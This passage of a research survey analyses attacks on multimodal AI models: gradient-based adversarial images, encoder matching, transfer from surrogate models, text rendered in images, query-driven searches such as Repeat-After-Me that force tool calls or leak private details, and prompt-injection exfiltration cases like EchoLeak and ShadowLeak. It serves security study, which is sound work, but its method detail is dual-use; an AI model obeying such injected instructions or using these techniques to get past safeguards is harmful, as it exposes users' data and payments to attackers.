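C is capacity, B is bandwidth, S is signal strength and N is noise. In their reading, an altered pixel adds noise, a harmful request written as an image weakens the signal the model recognises, and restricting what an agent may do limits bandwidth. They call this an interpretive abstraction, so it is an analogy, not a measurement.

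The division between model and system is the more useful part of the scheme, because an injected instruction can cause a breach even when every component is safe on its own. But the prediction flow includes both the supplier's altered scan and the employee's jailbreak, even though only the employee controls the request.

Sorting attacks by interaction shows what is specific to multimodal models, but it separates entry points poorly. Li and colleagues put BadVision, which requires a tampered encoder, under the same heading as attacks that require only an altered image. They also discuss FigStep, which presents requests as text in images, under both compromised integration and fused risk.

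A scheme based on who communicates with whom can also mislead. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting agents, describes an attack almost identical to our supplier's, in which an instruction hidden in an invoice replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. *A2AS* lists this as a user-to-agent attack, presumably because an employee submits the invoice, even though the employee is the victim.

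It helps to record the entry point separately from the rest of the attack. Liu and colleagues write an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first boundary the attacker breaches, M the technique, P the path through the system and E the final effect. For the hidden instruction, B₀ is the invoice text, M is prompt injection, P runs through the model's plan to the payment tool, and E is a payment to the wrong account. For the backdoored encoder, B₀ is the supply chain, even though the trigger may arrive years later in an ordinary upload.

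*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the boundary an attack crosses, the component it affects and the security property it violates. Its notation leaves out the order of events, so it can't show whether a malicious document corrupted the memory or the other way round.

### Entry points and the components that fail

Li and colleagues also claim that attackers can exploit alignment, which maps image features into the language model's space, and fusion, which combines those features with the text. They describe both as deeper and stealthier entry points than the input. In the formula, C does most of the alignment, and fusion happens inside L.

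If the weights are clean and the serving software is intact, an outsider controls at most x and q (counting any web text, tool output or memory as part of q). Apart from the random choice of tokens, those inputs determine everything that happens in C and L. So any harmful state that the outsider can cause inside the model comes from some pair (x, q), and blocking that pair blocks the attack. Alignment and fusion are places where the model fails, but the outsider can reach them only through x and q.

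The attacks that Li and colleagues cite mostly fit this account. The misalignment attacks either alter an image, for example with a patch that pushes image and text features apart, or poison the training data. Walmer and colleagues' backdoor, an example of fused risk, needs one trigger in the image and another in the text, but someone must first plant the backdoor during training.

The attack by Song and colleagues is a harder case because it manipulates features at the fusion stage to push the model across an estimated boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can change these features directly. An attacker targeting another company's service must find an input that has the same effect or break into the serving software, an access point already covered in this section.

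NIST allows the boundary to be drawn around a single element of a system, so Li and colleagues could answer that the fusion stage has its own attack surface, but an outsider can still reach that boundary only through an input. Liu and colleagues define a surface as the earliest boundary where the attacker can act, yet they count cross-modal alignment as the primary surface when an attacker targets it directly. This fits poorly with their definition, because an image designed to distort alignment still enters the system as an image.

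Li and colleagues' claim about defences is better supported, because a filter that examines each input separately may miss what fusion produces. Suppose one filter sees only the image and another sees only the text. An employee might upload a hotel receipt or a draft notice, and ask either what date it shows or for a copy with a later date. Three of the four combinations are ordinary office work, but a copy of the receipt with a later date is a forgery. Separate filters accept every combination of an accepted image and an accepted text, so they can stop the forgery only by rejecting every such receipt or every such request for a later date, and either rule also blocks legitimate work.

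A filter that reads x and q together avoids this limit, but it has to judge the combination and may make the same mistakes as the model. The weakness helps the employee more than the supplier, because the employee chooses both the image and the request. The supplier has to guess what the clerk will type, although a request like "pay this invoice" is easy to predict.

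## What attacks have achieved at each level of access

An outsider who controls x and q still has to find an input that works, and how hard that is depends on their access to the model. An attacker with the weights can calculate how to change an image. Without them, the attacker has to prepare the image on a substitute model, try many inputs and watch the answers, or write something the model can read.

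### White-box: calculating the image

Suppose the supplier has E, C and L, and wants the assistant to answer the request q with a chosen text t. The supplier looks for a small change δ to the invoice image x that makes t as likely as possible:

minimise −log p(t | x + δ, q) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss is −log p. It is large when the model would almost never write t, and falls to zero as t becomes certain. For a target of several tokens, the attacker computes the loss for each token as if the model had already written the tokens before it, then adds up the losses.

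At each step, the attacker runs the image and the request through the model, computes the loss, and runs the calculation backwards to get the gradient. If a colour value starts at 120 and the limit is 8/255, a positive gradient means that raising the value would raise the loss, so the attacker lowers it. In the simplest version, it drops by one level to 119. If the gradient is negative, the attacker raises it to 121. The attacker changes all 2.4 million values at once, then repeats the calculation on the new image. If a value moves more than 8 levels from where it started, the attacker sets it back to the limit, which in this example is 112 or 128. This is projected gradient descent, a standard method that researchers had already used for years against image classifiers.

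The supplier doesn't know exactly what the clerk will type, so an attacker can add up the loss over many requests and look for a single δ that does well on all of them.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that an image optimised to produce one kind of harmful text can also make a model comply with other kinds of harmful requests. They optimised an image for 5,000 steps to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, most of which had little to do with those sentences, and checked ten answers to each by hand. With an ordinary picture, the model complied 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of request. With an image optimised without a limit on how much it could change, the model complied 63% to 91% of the time. Compliance with requests about violence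 and crime, which the 66 sentences didn't cover, rose from 50% to 84%.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports image attacks that succeeded in every case tried on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, using at most 500 steps. Success required only that the output contain a chosen toxic phrase. The comparison with text attacks is more informative than the 100% success rate. The best text attacks then available, allowed 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4.

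That low figure didn't show that Vicuna was safe, because the attacks may have been weak. The researchers built test problems on GPT-2, an older text model, for which they had already found a working input by brute force. The stronger of the two text attacks still failed to solve nearly 90% of them.

The attacks in *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) come closest to the supplier's position. The researchers trained images against a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, using tens of thousands of ordinary instructions. In the first attack, the model had to output one exact string, a message with a link to a malicious site. In the second, it had to copy the user's text into a correctly formed command to email it to the attacker. The researchers tested these two attacks on 1,000 other instructions. The third attack was a jailbreak, and the fourth made the model answer questions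 as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

| Limit on the change | Exact string | Leaked text | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The first three attacks need only very small changes to the image. The exact-string attack is useless when pixel changes are limited to 2/255, but nearly certain to work at 4/255. The false-fact attack needs much larger changes, perhaps because the image has to change many different answers consistently.

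The researchers also confined the change to a square patch, which is closer to what a supplier who controls only a logo could do. A patch in a fixed position covering 7% of the image produced the exact string 95% of the time but leaked the user's text only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, it had to cover about half the image to produce the string 98% of the time.

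Later researchers extended these results to many more open models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, jailbroke every model they attacked directly in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had gone through safety training. A single image could jailbreak eight models at once in about the same number of steps. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, reached success rates of up to 93% with one image on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that a team at Florida International University used altered images to nearly double the number of harmful responses in tests on the smaller open model BLIP-2.

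### In what sense white-box results are upper bounds

An attacker who has the model's weights can still run any attack that doesn't need them. If the model, permitted changes and success criterion are the same, the best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack, so a defence that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands any black-box attack.

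A measured success rate can be lower than the worst-case rate, because researchers rarely find the best possible attack. Carlini and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a lower bound on a model's error. If an attack works 90% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least 90%.

In the table above, Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak succeeded 92% of the time under a limit of 8/255 but only 64% of the time with no limit. The 64% understates what an attacker with no limit could achieve, because that attacker could submit the same image that succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that the less restricted images made the model produce the expected opening of an answer without making it go on to answer.

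So a white-box success rate is best read as a rough ceiling on how well the same kind of attack would do with less access, not on how well other kinds would do. A sentence printed on the invoice might succeed against a model even if a particular pixel attack had failed against it.

### Gray-box: matching the encoder's output

With only the encoder, an attacker can't compute the loss above, but can still move the invoice's feature vectors towards those of a target image x_t:

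minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_t)‖² over δ

The method is the same as before, except that the gradient runs back only through E. If the feature vectors for the altered image and x_t match, C and L receive the same data for both. The model will then respond to the altered image as it would to x_t, even though the two images look different to a person.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) used this for jailbreaks in *Jailbreak in pieces*. They split a forbidden request into a vague, harmless-looking question and an image that supplied its subject. They optimised the image on CLIP, a public encoder that many open models reuse without retraining, in 10 to 15 minutes on a modest GPU. They tried four kinds of target: a phrase passed through CLIP's text encoder, a picture of words, a picture of a forbidden object, and a picture of both. They sent two models 6,400 queries, and three people judged the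 answers.

| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase from the text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

A plausible cause of the failure in the first row is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions, although CLIP is meant to place matching pictures and phrases near each other. An image pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the language model was trained to interpret. Bailey and colleagues had the same problem, so they trained on the model's outputs instead.

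LLaMA-Adapter V2 resisted the attacks better, but Shayegani and colleagues don't take this as evidence that it is safer. It interprets images poorly in general, so it also fails to recognise some of what the attacker puts in them.

They also tested the supplier's position, in which an innocent user asks for something ordinary, such as an email requesting a day off, while an altered image steers the reply. The reply contained the hidden content in 75% to 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Hidden text that gave the model a direct command rarely worked.

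Zhao and colleagues, also in 2023, matched images to target images with the encoders CLIP and BLIP, and tested the results on captioning and question answering. Bailey and colleagues note that Zhao's method makes the model misread data, while their own gives it hidden instructions. Against the invoice assistant, Zhao's method would make a bill for 1,900 look like one for 7,900, and hidden instructions would start a payment.

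At best, encoder matching makes the model behave as if it had received x_t, so if the model would refuse or ignore x_t shown openly, the disguised version fails too. The attacker gains concealment, which matters to a supplier whose invoices a clerk sees but hardly helps an employee working alone.

### What a fine-tuning service's loss reveals

A fine-tuning service can leak a different part of the system through the loss it usually reports to show how training on a customer's examples is going. This loss is typically the same quantity as in the white-box problem, averaged over the tokens of the example answers. A loss of 2.3 means that the model gave those tokens a geometric mean probability of about 10%, and a loss of 2.2 means about 11%.

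A customer who submits two versions of an input with the same desired answer can compare the losses the service returns and see which version brings the model closer to that answer. The ordinary query interface may not provide this information. In 2025, Labunets and colleagues used it to guide a search for prompt injections against closed models.

The loss a fine-tuning service reports is slower to obtain and less exact than a gradient. Each measurement requires a training run, training changes the model while the service measures its loss, and the service may average the loss over several examples. The signal helps an attacker only if the model offered for fine-tuning closely resembles the one the victim uses. An image attack would need a service that accepts images in its training examples.

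### Black-box: transfer from a surrogate model

Images calculated on a surrogate often fool other image classifiers, so researchers expected them to work against multimodal models too.

Early attempts to transfer attack images between models had mixed results. Qi and colleagues measured how often a model continued provocative text in a toxic way. An image prepared on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, but only from 9% to 18% on a LLaVA model with stronger safety training. They reported the best of four images for each pair of models, so an attacker with one try should expect less success. Bailey and colleagues trained an image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together to make a model output an exact string. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

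Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer on more than 40 open models. They optimised images against 30 models one at a time and against three groups of eight, and had another language model score how harmful and useful the answers were. The images showed little or no transfer to models they weren't optimised against, even when the surrogate and the target shared an encoder or a language model.

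The team then looked for conditions under which transfer would work. They built models from identical starting parts and gave some of them extra training data. An image made for the first model had a harmfulness score of 87.5% on that model and raised the score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. After two more passes through the same data, an image that had scored 87.5% scored about 40%, compared with about 30% for an unaltered image. Near-complete transfer required eight surrogates that were almost copies of the target, and even these failed to produce it when the target had gone through an additional stage of training.

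An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial model. But Schaeffer and colleagues noted that transferable attacks might still exist, even though they had failed to find any.

### UltraBreak and the 2024 study

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reported strong transfer from a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. Its attack, UltraBreak, differs from the earlier ones in three main ways.

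First, the attack randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image at every step, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values stops working under these conditions, so the optimiser has to find larger shapes. Second, the attack rewards outputs whose meaning is close to the target, whereas earlier attacks required an exact sequence of tokens. Third, the attacker rewrites the harmful request using a fixed template that encourages the model to comply, so the attack uses the request q as well as the image x.

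That third change makes the headline figures hard to interpret, because the template might be doing the work. Fortunately, Cui and colleagues also tested the template without the image. These are their success rates on 315 SafeBench requests:

| Model | No attack | Template only | Template and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (the surrogate) | 18% | 16% | 82% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23% | 51% | 73% |
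| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 12% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46% | 8% | 66% |

The LLaVA-1.6 results can't be used to measure transfer, because the model complied with most requests anyway. On the other three targets, the image added 22 to 58 points over the template alone, so the attack did transfer, and for GLM it transferred across model families.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the older kind of attack failed to transfer in both studies. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised for exact responses, without the random transformations or the template. When Cui and colleagues ran Qi's older method in their own setting, it averaged 41% on SafeBench across the five target models other than the surrogate, the same as with no attack.

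Another possible reason for the difference is that UltraBreak's constraints produced patterns resembling letters. Cui and colleagues argue that these patterns transfer because models from different developers all learn to read text. If they are right, UltraBreak succeeds partly because its patterns are more like writing than invisible pixel changes. The attack also sets no limit on how strange the image may look, which would suit the employee better than the supplier.

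The results on commercial models are much weaker. UltraBreak succeeded on 39% of requests with GPT-4.1 nano, 42% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% with Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 26%, 28% and 6% without an attack. These are small or older models, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about 50 requests, so each gain amounts to five to seven additional successes. Transfer was also generally weaker with larger target models. UltraBreak is good evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer between open models of moderate size, but it gives little reason to expect much success against the largest commercial ones.

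Transfer seems easier when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe a picture. Dong and colleagues' images made Bard do this in 2023, and Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Zhaoyi Li and others claim, in the title, over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Cui and colleagues class this as work on image recognition, separate from jailbreaks. A supplier who wants the model to give a wrong total is therefore more likely to succeed using a surrogate model than one who wants to trigger a specific payment.

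### Black-box: text and scenes the model can read

The simplest attacks need no surrogate model, because the attacker puts readable words or a recognisable scene in the image. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) rendered harmful requests as plain black text on a white background, without disguising them, and sent them to three models in seven languages. The figures, from June 2025, are average success rates over three samples of 140 requests.

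| Model | English, typed | English, as image | Slovenian, typed | Slovenian, as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2% | 3% | 9% | 29% |

The image raised attack success on all three models in Slovenian, but in English it made little difference to two and helped the third resist. In Valencian, it also raised the success rate on GPT-4.1 mini from 1% to 32%. The most likely explanation is that developers' safety training covers typed English best, and that the weaknesses from using another language and from using an image add up. The researchers translated the requests automatically, so odd phrasing may account for some of the effect.

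More elaborate versions do better. FigStep presents a request as an unfinished list in an image and asks the model to complete it. In Cui and colleagues' SafeBench comparison, FigStep averaged 67% and UltraBreak 71% on the five models other than UltraBreak's surrogate, and FigStep scored higher on two of the five. FigStep requires a new image for every request, but anyone can make one in a word processor, so the employee would have little reason to use gradients.

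In Shayegani and colleagues' experiments, pictures of objects were as effective a target as pictures of words. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which pop-up windows redirected agents that operate a computer from screenshots.

### Black-box: searching with repeated queries

An attacker who sees the model's answers can use them to improve the next attempt. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates this for jailbreaks. It keeps a library of ways to transform the text and image of a harmful request. Agents trained by reinforcement learning combine these transformations and adjust the combination based on the target's responses. The reported success rate exceeds 95% on commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini.

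The success criterion was generous, counting answers that gave only partial help or combined a refusal with useful details. The attacker also wrote both the text and the image, which our employee can do but our supplier can't. Under these conditions, the result shows that an attacker with only an account can reach success rates similar to those of white-box attacks on open models.

### Repeat-After-Me

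Chen and colleagues set a much harder task in September 2026. The attacker controls only one image. The user asks a genuine question about the document in that image, the question is unrelated to the attacker's aim, and the attack succeeds only if the model does something specific and harmful.

The experiments had two main scenarios of 100 cases each, using scanned documents from a public question-answering benchmark. In the first, the model had a tool and an instruction to use it only if the user explicitly asked. The attacker had to make the model call that tool with exactly the right name and arguments, in the format that the software would act on. A description of the call or a misspelt argument counted as failure. In the second, the system prompt contained invented personal details and an instruction to keep them private, and the attacker had to extract one particular detail.

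The attack adds one line of text at the top of the image. The line specifies how the answer should begin, so the model can follow it and still answer the user's question, whereas earlier attacks described a different task and needed the model to abandon the user's request. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposes 32 versions of the line at each step. The attacker tries them all on the target, a judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next step. The search stops at the first success or after 50 steps, or up to 1,600 queries per case. A library of previously successful wordings supplies better starting points.

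| Target | Tool call, gradient transfer | Tool call, plain written instruction | Tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Private detail, Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0–10% | 18% | 85% | 99% |

The gradient column covers three methods. The first optimised the image on four CLIP encoders, the second matched the image's features to those of a malicious target, and the third optimised the image on three recent open models, with no limit on how much it could change. Only the second caused a correct tool call on a commercial model, in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues built the third to be deliberately strong, but it failed in every case, even against open models related to its three surrogates.

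A plausible reason that attacks forcing a specific tool call transfer between models less well than attacks on classifiers is that they must get every token right. A classifier chooses among a fixed list of labels, so a rough push in the right direction is often enough. A tool call of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and small differences in how models split text or format a conversation may be enough to make one token wrong.

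The search matters most on the models that resist best. With the library but no search, a single attempt caused the tool call in 6% of cases on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 75% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Successful attacks took a median of 17 steps on Claude, 12 on GPT-5.5 and one on Gemini. At 32 queries a step, that is roughly 540, 380 and 32 queries. A test that allowed one try would have rated the first two models as nearly safe. (With 100 cases, a rate of 47% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.)

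Our supplier can't send the assistant hundreds of invoices, but they could open their own account with the same model provider, practise there, and send only the finished invoice. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this by moving the optimised line to a different document with a different question, where it still worked in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Lines optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini, so readable text, unlike calculated pixels, transferred between companies' models.

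The supplier also has to keep the clerk from noticing the line. Fading it into the page cut the attack's success rate from 47% to zero on Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. Moving the line from the top of the page to the middle cut the rate to 18% on Claude and zero on GPT-5.5. On those two models, the attack depends on text that an attentive person would notice.

Another test targeted OpenClaw, a software agent that people can connect to a group chat. The attacker could send a message as well as an image, and had to make the agent overwrite one of its instruction files without posting anything else. In a simulation, messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an optimised image raised the rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then used one such image and message to make a real OpenClaw agent download and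 run a malicious script.

Two details of the set-up probably favoured the attacker. First, the image arrived in the user's turn, whereas some systems deliver outside documents as tool output. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well there, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority. Second, the search ran against models without added protection, although none of the simple defences the team tried afterwards reduced success to near zero on all three models. Even so, the attacker could make three leading commercial models of early 2026 take exact, harmful actions without access to weights or probabilities, and without control over the request.

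### Audio and video

The white-box method also works on sound and video with few modifications. Jain and colleagues write a multimodal attack as a set of changes, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each input and each with its own limit. A sound recording, like an image, is a list of numbers. One second at a common sampling rate has 16,000 of them, and an attacker can use the gradient to adjust each one. In a video, the attacker can split the change between the frames and the soundtrack so that neither is altered much.

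Spoken jailbreaks have succeeded at high rates, but there is far less evidence than for images. Three levels of access and four attacker goals make twelve combinations, so the four video works in that survey leave at least eight untested unless some cover more than one. Qi and colleagues predicted in 2023 that their attack would extend to audio and other sensors, but tested only images. The image results can't show whether calculated changes to sound transfer as poorly as calculated changes to pixels, or whether a spoken instruction in a recording can trigger an exact tool call as reliably as a printed line.

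## Is black-box access the main practical threat?

A readable line of text refined over a few hundred queries worked far better against the leading commercial models than images calculated with gradients. Results like this support a common view among people who build defences, that the attacker to worry about has only an ordinary account. Zhang and colleagues rely on this view when they leave white-box attackers out of their threat model. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion.

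1. Developers offer the most capable and most widely used models without their weights.
2. Anyone can get query access to these models cheaply.
3. Query access is enough to cause harm.
4. In the incidents on record, attackers used ordinary interfaces.
5. So defenders should put the black-box attacker first.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives another reason to start with black-box access. It studies defences for text models and considers only users who type a single prompt and see only the answer. An attack that works under those restrictions also works for anyone with more access, so a defender who ignores it is exposed to every attacker. However, a defence that stops this user may still fail against someone who has the weights.

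### Who can query what

Developers keep the weights of their most capable models private. Claude, GPT and Gemini, the commercial models that Chen and colleagues attacked, are available only through interfaces. It is harder to establish how widely open-weight models are used, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own servers has no reason to tell anyone.

Capability may also matter less than the first premise implies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class.

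Getting an account isn't hard. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, sent Claude over 16 million queries to train their own models on the answers. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and got around regional restrictions. They averaged roughly 670 queries per account, more than the 540 or so that Repeat-After-Me typically needed to make Claude Opus 4.7 call a tool. But these companies had money to spend, so the episode is better evidence that account rules fail to keep out a determined attacker than that a small-time fraudster could afford access.

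An attacker can also have access to a model without access to the system built on it. A supplier who practises attacks on the provider's model still can't query the invoice assistant itself or see its standing instructions and filters.

The tool calls and leaked personal details in Chen and colleagues' tests support the third premise well, and Luo and Han's results on text models also support it. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o, an older model. The best attack prepared with gradients on another model got 16 requests answered, with up to 15 tries each. The best fixed template, which required no access to model weights, got 98 answered with up to 36 tries each. The extra tries explain little of the gap, because plain requests succeeded 7 times with 15 tries and 8 times with 36. The gap was smaller on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gradient-based attack got 44 requests answered and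 the template got 60.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The best-known argument for the fourth premise predates today's multimodal assistants. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security teams haven't prioritised algorithmic attacks. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

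The researchers then got data from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's security tests, the researchers looked closely at 100 of the others, whose makers had cropped, masked or stretched page elements such as logos. So real attackers were using decades-old tricks to alter images and mislead a model.

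However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. An attacker with gradients would try to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and a page that achieved this would never have reached the experts. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they closed by answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

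Microsoft's testers adopted the slogan after finding that crude methods fooled many vision models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises testing simple techniques first, along with attacks on the whole system. This is useful evidence about what works on real products, but criminals may choose different methods from testers.

Two of the other case studies show what attackers face besides the model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, the first of which are meant to block bulk attacks. It delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. The other case was a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Saving queries presumably took the winners longer, and attack studies almost never measure that time.

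The slogan about gradients also differs from the fourth premise. An attacker who prepares an image on a surrogate model computes gradients but has only black-box access to the target. An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Repeat-After-Me uses much the same loop, but a language model proposes the changes.

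### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions disguised as normal business text. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetches the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker.

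The attack got past an input-side classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a rule about which sites could supply images. The attacker sent the instructions as text and used an image's address to send the data out. Because the model never processed an image, a defence that inspected incoming images would not have stopped the attack.

The EchoLeak attacker had less than black-box access to Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's threat model allows the attacker to send email but not to query Copilot, which only the organisation's own users can do. The attacker sees nothing of Copilot's answers except whatever data leaks out. This attacker resembles our supplier much more than our employee, and the usual definition of black-box access fits poorly.

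*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public heard about it in June. EchoLeak is strong evidence that an outsider with no account could have stolen data from a widely used product, though Microsoft knew of no use against customers.

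ShadowLeak, a similar attack from the same year, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker used visually hidden text in an email to instruct the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have seen nothing in its own logs. Again, OpenAI fixed the flaw, and there was no sign of a campaign against the public.

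### Injections on live websites

People have put instructions for AI systems on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

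Few of these look like the work of thieves. The researchers assigned one or more purposes to each injection:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

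About 81% of the injections in the archive came from the sites' own operators. Many of these operators were trying to keep AI crawlers away, so it is hard to call them attackers.

The injections didn't work well either. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%, while closed models complied in only 5 of 800 trials. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because long pages often caused errors before a model had produced a usable summary. The models also had no tools, so these trials can't show what an agent would have done next.

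This search covered only text, so it would have missed instructions inside images. It also missed unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English. For multimodal systems, where the injections were matters more than how many there were. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata, so a model that works from screenshots wouldn't receive them. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, only 236 injections were visible to a person.

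Google researchers reached similar conclusions in April 2026. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few unsophisticated attempts at theft or sabotage. They saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no underlying counts. Both studies used the same archive, Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

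There are some signs of a profit motive. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, reported the first web page it had seen that was designed to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. Still, someone who wants a banned advert approved has a clearer reason to persist than a prankster.

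### What providers can see

Most of the evidence about criminals comes from AI companies' own threat reports. The people described in the two reports cited here clearly used ordinary interfaces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations and fraud, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams.

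In an influence operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), much of what the users did required no attack on the model. They asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links, format data for spreadsheets and polish work reports, all of which an office worker might ask for. If the model was never going to refuse these requests, nobody had to jailbreak it, and a defence that looks for adversarial inputs would have found nothing unusual. The operation also involved an AI-edited image, which a probably fake account posted on X. The image was meant for people and was not used to deceive the model.

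| Case | What the attacker could do | What reached the model | Known use by real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Publish a web page | Altered images | Yes |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Send an email | Text | None |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Send an email | Text hidden from the reader | None |
| Injections on websites, 2025–26 | Edit a web page | Text; neither survey searched images | Yes, but rarely for theft |
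| Influence operation, 2026 | Use ChatGPT accounts | Typed requests | Yes |

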